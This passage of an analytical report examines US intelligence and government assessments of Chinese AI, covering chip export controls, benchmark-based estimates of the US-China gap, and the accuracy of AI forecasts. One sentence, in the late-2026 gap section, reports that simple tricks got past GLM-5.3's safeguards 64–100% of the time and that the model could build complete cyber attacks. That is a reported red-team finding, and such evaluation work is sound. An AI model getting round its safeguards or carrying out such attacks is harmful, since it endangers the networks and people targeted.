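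The agencies also do not review their earlier judgements in the passages on AI, though they have done so on other subjects. In 2023, for example, they admitted that Russian cyber activity around the war in Ukraine "fell short of the pace and impact we had expected". A similar statement about AI would help readers decide how much to trust the next forecast.

### Criticism of the 2026 edition and the case for caution

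Two writers from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reviewed the 2026 edition in The National Interest (2026). They praised its analysis of cyber threats and thought it sharper than the administration's security and defence strategies, but complained that it "hedges on the most pressing threats", including current cyber operations against the United States and the most likely course of a crisis over Taiwan.

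Defense One objected more to the near absence of AI in propaganda or election interference from the 2026 report and its hearing. At the 2024 hearing on the threat assessment, the Director of National Intelligence, the director of the CIA and the State Department's intelligence chief had all discussed the subject. Defense One pointed out that the Trump administration and the Republican party had spent two years dismantling efforts against misinformation. This doesn't prove that politics shaped the report, but the omission is not reliable evidence that the agencies thought the threat had shrunk.

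In 2024 the agencies wrote that governments were "likely" to use generative AI for transnational repression, which means harassing or attacking critics who live abroad. Defense One was too quick to call this trend "well underway", because its evidence was the spread of AI-made disinformation on social media, which is a different activity.

In OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*, cyber intelligence analyst Emilio Iasiello defended the agencies against complaints about the cyber section, but his argument applies to AI too. He thinks a public assessment should show how the government ranks threats, and that companies and officials who need details can get them through restricted channels. He thinks the value of such a document lies in its reliability, and that more detail could expose secret sources or tempt analysts to fill gaps with speculation.

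Secrecy is a good reason to leave out the names of hacking groups or the evidence behind a judgement, but a weaker reason to leave out a probability, which usually reveals little about sources. The agencies already publish some specific judgements. The 2026 edition projects that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. In 2024 the agencies called Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "unlikely to lose" that year's election. They also published their disagreement about the origin of COVID-19, naming some of the agencies on each side. Readers cannot judge a document's reliability if its claims about the future could never turn out wrong.

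The agencies have better reasons for caution. They may not know whether China will lead in 2030, though they could say so, as they did about quantum computing. Publishing odds could also lead officials to press for a higher or lower number to support their policies. Kozlowskyj expects the 2026 edition to add to pressure on the government to reconsider its cuts to research funding, and a stated probability of China overtaking the United States would be even more useful in such arguments. But a vague statement about China's ambitions can serve the same purpose, and nobody can later show that it was wrong.

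### The bill for an estimate of Chinese AI

On 18 December 2025, Representatives Eugene Vindman, a Democrat, and August Pfluger, a Republican, introduced a bill that would order a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Chinese AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025) would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the estimate to Congress within 180 days of the act becoming law.

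The sponsors are mainly worried about how Chinese AI systems might affect their users. The estimate would have to assess whether commercial Chinese systems discriminate by ethnicity, religion, politics or nationality, and whether China could use them for surveillance or influence operations. It would also cover the risks that the global spread of these systems poses to democratic norms, civil liberties and military decisions.

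Analysts could answer some of this well, because anyone can put thousands of test questions to a released model and look for bias in the answers. But the bill does not require the same tests on American models, and without them it would be hard to tell which biases are specific to Chinese systems. The bill's very broad definition of AI covers any software that performs tasks "requiring human-like cognition", including prediction, so the estimate might have to include software that recommends products to shoppers as well as frontier models.

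The bill requires an analysis of training data and model designs, which could give some indication of how capable Chinese AI is. But it does not require an assessment of that capability, of how fast it is improving or of whether China can keep improving it under American export controls. The agencies could meet every requirement without saying whether China is likely to catch up.

But it does ask for recommendations on how the agencies and American allies should "counter malign uses" of Chinese AI. Such recommendations would be awkward in an NIE, since intelligence analysts are supposed to inform policy without advocating it. If the same paper assessed the threat and recommended a countermeasure, readers might reasonably wonder whether one had influenced the other.

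The House referred the bill to its intelligence committee the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if it passed this month, the estimate would not be due until June 2027, and the bill does not require a public version. The agencies don't need a new law to write an estimate of Chinese AI, and they may already have written one in secret.

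## Whether China could sustain frontier AI under chip export controls

The American intelligence agencies have published no estimate of whether China can keep producing frontier models without the best American chips. Other officials have said a good deal about it, mostly in the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and tests Chinese models. China has stayed behind, as these officials intended, but they never said how far behind the controls would keep it. Their best-known estimate, of how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025, poorly predicted how many chips Chinese buyers would receive. Washington has also changed the controls so often that the original forecast can no longer be tested cleanly.

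### The controls and the forecast behind them

On 7 October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that companies would need licences to send China the machines for making advanced chips or the most powerful AI chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. BIS planned to refuse most applications.

Companies train frontier models on thousands of these chips at once. If Chinese companies could neither buy them nor make good substitutes, their models should fall further behind each time American companies bought a new generation of chips. That forecast depended on chips remaining the main limit on AI progress, smuggling staying small, Chinese factories failing to catch up, and Washington keeping the controls in place.

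Three weeks before the announcement, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, instead of staying a couple of generations ahead. This was a goal, like China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but no official attached a number of months or a date to it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that the people he asked in Washington in 2026 still had no clear answer to how far ahead of China would be far enough.

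The first version of the rules had a large gap because it covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its best chip at the time, the H100, and sold the result to China as the H800, which could still calculate about as fast. For a year, until BIS closed the gap in October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy chips nearly as good as the banned ones.

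### Huawei's 7-nanometre phone

In August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Washington had already cut Huawei off from the leading foreign chip factories. The 2022 export rules were also supposed to keep American machines out of Chinese factories working at about 14 nanometres or below, where smaller numbers denote newer generations of chip.

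It surprised politicians more than it should have. The analysis company TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, before the controls existed. Nobody outside China knew how many such chips SMIC could make.

In September 2023 Raimondo told Congress that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". Huawei then sold millions of phones containing them. By April 2024 she was arguing that the chip was years behind American ones and that this showed the controls were working. Her focus had shifted from how many chips China could make to how good they were, and she never said how many would count as "scale".

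She had a point about quality. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and which China cannot buy. SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each pass can introduce a misalignment, so fewer chips work and each working chip costs more. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that the lack of EUV machines was still China's main bottleneck. A laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use was probably years away.

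### DeepSeek's models of early 2025

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower price. Investors responded by selling Nvidia shares, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

No published official forecast had ruled out such a model. The forecasts it contradicted came mainly from people outside government, some of whom had already changed their minds. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in May 2024 that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China, but by November he thought China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

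The release was also weaker evidence against the controls than it seemed. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time on 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $5.6 million to rent. That figure left out earlier experiments and the price of the chips, though many readers took it for the whole cost of developing the model. The H800s were also the chips that BIS had failed to cover in 2022, so DeepSeek's success is better evidence about the first version of the controls than about the stricter one.

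Officials and Nvidia disagree about which other chips DeepSeek had. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that the company had obtained large volumes of the banned H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side published its evidence, and Nvidia had an interest in denying that its banned chips were reaching China.

Officials also described the gap differently. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first government tests of DeepSeek's models in a press release from NIST, his department's standards institute, and said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". The two statements do not strictly conflict, since a model six months behind could still be "far behind" in Lutnick's sense,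 but they give very different impressions of the race.

### The estimate of 200,000 chips

The most specific official estimate concerned Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told a House hearing that Huawei's "production capacity" for these chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*; see also Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). He gave no likelihood or confidence level, but warned that America should take no comfort from the figure because China was catching up quickly.

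The Wall Street Journal had already reported a much higher number, saying that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company, compared that report with the official figure, which it attributed to Lutnick.

The later sales data fit the newspaper better. Chan, citing the research company IDC, told Congress that Chinese chips took 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025 and that about half of those were Huawei's. IDC put the whole market at about 4 million cards, so Huawei's share comes to

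$$4{,}000{,}000 \times 0.41 \times 0.5 \approx 820{,}000$$

That is four times the official figure, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Kessler estimated what Huawei could produce in a year, while IDC counted what customers received, including chips made from parts Huawei had stockpiled. The word "chip" is also ambiguous. An Ascend 910C contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, and a 910B contains one, so 400,000 dies are enough for 200,000 910Cs or 400,000 910Bs. Kessler may have been roughly right about China's factories, but anyone who used his number to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies would get from Huawei was badly misled.

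The government's estimate then rose tenfold in six months. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that White House officials believed Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. The new figure emerged just as President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell better chips to China. It supported that decision, since there is less reason to withhold a product that the buyer can make at home. Kessler had given his low figure while defending the controls to Congress. This does not prove that anyone changed an estimate to fit a policy, but the government should have explained the increase publicly, and it did not.

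By April 2026 the reported production plans were more modest. Chan cited 750,000 units of Huawei's new Ascend 950PR and 500,000 AI chips from Cambricon, another Chinese company. Older Huawei models would add to the total. Actual output could fall short of these plans, because Chinese factories have often had trouble producing enough working chips.

### Smuggled, stockpiled and rented chips

Chinese companies have other sources of computing power, and these are much harder to count than factory output. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A government cannot tell from a range that wide whether smuggling is a minor or a major source of supply.

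Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts may explain most of the dispute about its output. Before American officials found out, intermediaries ordered Ascend dies for Huawei from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's most advanced chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had received more than 2 million of them. Each 910C uses two, so that is enough for a million 910Cs without any dies from Chinese factories. Huawei had also stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and which Washington restricted in December 2024. Because these stocks will run out, Huawei's 2025 deliveries may overstate how many chips it can keep producing. Qian thinks a shortage of advanced chips and memory is still the binding limit on Chinese computing power, and that China's abundant electricity cannot make up for it.

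Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Until November 2026 the controls dealt mainly with where chips went and who bought them, so a Chinese laboratory could train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, without importing any. No estimate of China's chip supply would include those chips, even though the model's test scores would reflect their use.

### Turning chips and test scores into months

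Chip counts are a poor measure of the capability gap unless they are adjusted for how powerful the chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin. At low numerical precision, the Huawei chip can do 2 quadrillion operations per second and the Nvidia chip 50 quadrillion. If the 750,000 Huawei chips planned for 2026 were all that fast, they would match only 30,000 Rubins. Huawei partly compensates by wiring hundreds of chips into one system, but this uses more electricity.

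Training compute is a step closer to what matters. It is the total number of calculations used to train a model, and for most language models it is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values the model uses for each word fragment and $D$ is the number of fragments in its training data. DeepSeek V3 used 37 billion values and 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ calculations. Epoch AI, a research group, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $2 \times 10^{25}$, six times as many. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so by this measure V3 was more than 21 months behind. Yet V3 was clearly the better model, because its designers had learned to get more from each calculation. Chinese laboratories have had strong reasons to work on this. Anyone who had estimated China's position in early 2025 from its computing power alone would have put it too far back.

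Test scores avoid that problem. Testers count the months between the release of the first American model to reach a given score and the release of the first Chinese model to match it, much as the CIA compared dates for Soviet computers in 1985.

The best official evidence about Chinese AI comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing office inside NIST, though its reports rest on open tests and are not intelligence estimates. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released that April, on nine sets of problems in five fields. It then fitted a statistical model from educational testing, treating the AI models as students, to estimate each one's ability and each problem's difficulty together. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a problem by ten, so GPT-5.5's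 odds were $10^{460/400}$, or about 14, times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. American models had gained 460 points in that time, or roughly 58 a month. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 was 28 points either way, or about half a month of progress. Most of the uncertainty about the eight-month gap comes from the choice of tests.

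### What the American tests found

In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It judged Kimi the best Chinese model yet but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's previous model, and it did not give a gap in months. Kimi scored 93% to GPT-5's 92% on one set of mathematics problems, but 40% to GPT-5's 74% on a set of hacking problems.

The gap was smaller by the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) released on 16 June, was level overall with a GPT model released about six months earlier, in December 2025. In hacking, it was level with a Claude model released about four months earlier, in February. Both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

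Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The testers sensibly did not estimate the gap in months, because they had been able to run only a few tests.

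### Objections to the method

When the DeepSeek V4 results came out, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, whereas the index of the independent company Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. Lutnick's press release had given people good reason to be suspicious. But two months later CAISI reported a smaller gap, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed political line. The trend that The Decoder disputed was also based on very few Chinese models.

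The choice of tests matters more. On the tests DeepSeek picked for its own report, DeepSeek V4 looked about as good as American models two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two sets that were not public, which is better practice because a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. DeepSeek V4 was five points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a well-known public test of software repairs and 16 points behind on CAISI's private software test. Leaked questions could explain the difference, although the private test may just be harder.

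The eight-month figure is also an average across fields in which the gap varies widely. Mathematics counted for a fifth of the total score, and DeepSeek V4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 all got more than 90% on all three mathematics tests, so those tests barely distinguished the models. In hacking, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 scored 32%, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of the problems.

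Small changes in how testers run a model can also affect its score. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Zhipu recommends. On the browser test, CAISI gave the same model 21% in its own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. These differences are too small to make China look level with America, but they could easily change an estimated gap of six months to five or seven.

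### The gap in late 2026

Several groups have used the same approach with different tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind American models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind overall and probably six. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3, Zhipu's successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.

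| When | Who estimated it | Model and subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI (US government) | DeepSeek V4, overall | About 8 months |
| Same report | DeepSeek's own test results (company) | DeepSeek V4, overall | About 2 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI (US government), by release dates | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI (British government) | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 months |
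| July 2026 | Mowshowitz (commentator) | Kimi K3, overall | At least 4, probably 6 |
| After August 2026 | Barry (research group) | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware (press) | Chinese models generally | Could grow to 9 months |

These estimates agree fairly well, apart from DeepSeek's own figure. They are less independent than they look because the testers share some methods and problems. They also cover only released models.

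The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the date and the index used. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that China's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but ninth by September, after American companies had released newer models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. Much of the increase from 6% to 28% comes from using a different index, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests in ways that hurt the Chinese models.

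The gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Mowshowitz remarked that "the months are denser now," meaning that when models improve faster, six months brings more progress than it used to.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China drew a more alarming conclusion in November 2026. They reported that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, above all cyber security. They relied partly on *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. They also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time.

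Five months is not very different from Barry's six or seven, so the committees' evidence does not show that China has caught up. Their argument about safety is stronger. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, but anyone can download GLM-5.3, so defenders have only the few months of the US lead to prepare. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in giving this warning, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The committees received classified briefings and added a classified annex, so they may have had evidence that outsiders cannot assess.

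### How long the controls themselves lasted

The controls have lasted four years, but they have changed repeatedly, and officials have predicted the changes poorly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators there was no deal to trade chips for Chinese rare earths. In July the government said it would license H20 sales, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to an agreement on rare-earth magnets. By August Nvidia had agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

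Lutnick also predicted that selling China inferior American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, and DeepSeek is now moving its software to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. So far the prediction looks wrong, although Washington's reversals gave Chinese companies another reason not to rely on American supplies.

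The largest retreat came in December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 can do more than six times as many calculations per second as the H20. In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing licences for such chips by default and began judging each application separately.

In November 2026 the government tightened the controls again. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule, due to take effect on 19 November, that covers renting computing power. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. The largest American data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule can also apply to chips already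 installed abroad.

The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on chip exports and which BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that under the new rule BIS will review licence applications case by case instead of imposing a ban, so how strict the rule is in practice depends on decisions that officials have yet to make.

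Later governments kept redefining the controls, which makes a 2022 forecast about their effect hard to test. The architects of the 2022 rules could have taken credit if China had fallen two years behind by now, and since it hasn't, they can blame the H800, the rented chips or the H200.

### Did the controls fail or slow China down?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. Huang had a financial interest in the question because Nvidia had lost billions of dollars in sales, but some evidence supports his view. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market. Chinese laboratories still trail by only months, and Chinese chipmakers plan to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Chan thinks the controls pushed Beijing into a much more serious effort to make its own chips and may speed up Chinese chipmaking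 in the long run. Some of that effort would have happened anyway, because in 2014 China had already set a goal of leading in chips by 2030.

Chan also thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making it hard to get large amounts of computing power. Consistent with this, the best Chinese model has been behind in every American government evaluation since 2025. But this is partly because Chinese companies have less money to spend, which makes the effect of the controls hard to isolate. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought more Nvidia chips, but they could not have afforded as many as their American rivals.

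Chinese laboratories' reliance on American models complicates both views. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from distillation, and American security agencies accused Chinese developers of it in September 2026. Chan thinks it explains only part of their progress, since they also publish original research that American scientists respect. A laboratory that depends on distillation can follow American companies closely but would find it hard to overtake them. Its small gap in test scores would be weak evidence of how it would do if those companies cut it off.

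On balance, the evidence suggests that the export controls slowed China's progress on AI models, though nobody has measured by how much. They did not stop China from making near-frontier models, but no official had publicly forecast that they would. If the controls were also meant to keep China from building its own chip industry, they have probably been counterproductive.

Some supporters of the controls argue that it is too early to judge them, because chips last for years and Chinese laboratories are still using what they bought, stored or rented under looser rules. This is plausible, but it can't be tested without a date by which the controls should have had an effect. The new rental rule makes it possible to set one. In late November Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region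 had spare capacity. One would expect both if renting had mattered a great deal. If it did, the gap on CAISI's scale should be clearly wider than eight months by the end of 2027, provided that BIS does not license the same chips back to Chinese customers.

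## Forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and long-range outlooks on AI

American officials never said how far behind the chip controls would keep China, but thousands of people outside government have made AI forecasts with numbers and dates. Their forecasts for the next year or so have mostly been better than guessing. They did much worse on the biggest advances, especially those in mathematics, which came years or decades earlier than most of them expected. Intelligence analysts and outside forecasters do not seem to have answered the same AI questions in any public test, so it is unclear which group would do better.

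### Outlooks 20 years ahead

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* reports are the American agencies' own long-range outlooks. From 1997 the council published one every four years to help each new administration plan for the next two decades. For the 2004 edition, about the world in 2020, it consulted hundreds of experts on five continents, according to Defense One (2020). But the council says in the foreword to the edition on 2040 that it does not aim to offer a specific prediction. That is reasonable for a planning document, but it makes the reports hard to score, because whether or not the future resembles a scenario, the result does not show if the council judged the odds correctly.

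The Tauri Group, a consultancy, looked for specific claims when it scored old technology forecasts for the US Defense Secretary's office in 2012. By the standard described in New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a forecast that driverless vehicles will do a particular military supply job by a particular year can be scored, but a forecast that robotics will become more important is too vague.

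Fye and colleagues (2013) tested which of nine attributes of those forecasts, such as the field and the method, affected accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon clearly did. Quantitative methods were best for predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. The forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Recent forecasts of AI capabilities, by contrast, have mostly put advances too late.

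Hit rates in studies of past technology forecasts vary widely. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. The current American probability scale defines "very likely" as 80–95%, and by that standard Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

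Forecasts of military technology have scored better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, checked what several writers of the 1990s had expected armies to have by 2020, from guns and missiles to unmanned systems. Kott wrote in War on the Rocks that such long horizons matter because a major weapon often takes about two decades to go from concept to first use. In a 2025 summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on how one defines an accurate forecast. But they also found that accuracy differed greatly between information technologies and other kinds, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how accurate AI forecasts are.

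A hit rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts, examined these studies in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* and concluded that it could learn little from them. The old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, and nobody had made simple baseline forecasts at the time for comparison. Many were also too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion by then, but it could only play chess, so people could disagree about whether it counts.

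### SciCast and INFER

IARPA, the intelligence research agency that sponsored the geopolitical tournament, also paid for a market in science and technology forecasts. SciCast, which George Mason University ran from 2013 to 2015, had more than 10,000 participants and 700 questions. Participants traded mainly for points. The market was designed to link related questions so that they could forecast one event on the condition that another happened first. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, independent testers found that SciCast exceeded existing accuracy benchmarks "by up to 40%". The 40% figure is the best result, and the agency's summary gives no separate score for AI.

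In January 2014, SciCast participants put the chance that Amazon would use drones for commercial deliveries by the end of 2017 at slightly above 50%, according to George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014). Amazon flew a parcel to a customer in a British trial in December 2016 but did not begin regular drone deliveries in the United States until 2022. Whether the question's wording covers the trial hardly affects the forecast's Brier score, which is about 0.25 either way because the forecast was near 50%. The wording would matter a great deal, however, to a government that wanted to know whether delivery drones would soon be common.

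INFER, a later platform for questions that matter to American policy, is now part of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It gives its members relative Brier scores, which compare each person with others who answered the same question. This solves a problem with the Canadian intelligence forecasts, where nobody could tell whether good scores came from skill or easy questions. But a relative score cannot show whether the whole crowd was wrong. If a breakthrough happens after everyone else gave it a 3% chance, a person who said 5% gets the best relative score despite also having thought it very unlikely.

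### The Metaculus record on AI

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has published separate scores for AI. Some years before the advances of 2026, its staff examined every AI question that had been settled by then. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A version that gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result away from 50% scored 0.182.

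Critics had called the community's forecasts "near chance", citing a score of 0.237 from a smaller set of questions. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores badly when events really are uncertain. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair defence of the forecasters' calibration, but it doesn't show that their forecasts were very useful. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, which is also easy to beat. If 29% of the events happened, for example, answering 29% every time would have scored 0.206.

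Metaculus did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Forecasters answered these with a whole range of possibilities, and Metaculus scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_0^1\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]\right)^2dx$$

Here the possible answers run from 0 to 1, $y$ is the true answer and $F(x)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to an answer of $x$ or less. $\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The score is the average of the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the answer be $x$ or less?" The community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for someone who treated every answer as equally likely. This baseline is also easy to beat, because few people who follow AI would consider every answer equally likely.

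The Canadian intelligence analysts' Brier score of 0.074 cannot be fairly compared with Metaculus's 0.207 (lower is better) because the two sets of questions were too different.

### The 2022 tournament

The clearest evidence of a systematic error comes from forecasts made in 2022, before ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought together 169 people. Some were superforecasters, who had excellent records on world events, and others were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions they were asked had answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

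| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: best score on competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU: best score on exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY: best score on questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gets a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, close to the worst possible. The experts' 8.6% gets about 0.84, so knowing the field did not help them much.

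Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

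The tournament was also meant to show whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions showed no link to how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100. Accurate predictions about next year's AI models are therefore weak grounds for trusting someone's forecast for the end of the century.

### Forecasts for 2025

A group that followed AI closely did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which was a reason to suspect their forecasts would be too high.

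| Measure | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
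| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. For some tests, the table uses the higher starting scores that OpenAI's o3 model had just set, though some participants answered before the survey included those scores. The RE-Bench result may understate how well the best AI of 2025 could do, because nobody had run some of the strongest models on it.

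Participants also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. They gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Many had doubted that AI could give novices meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much about the participants' accuracy.

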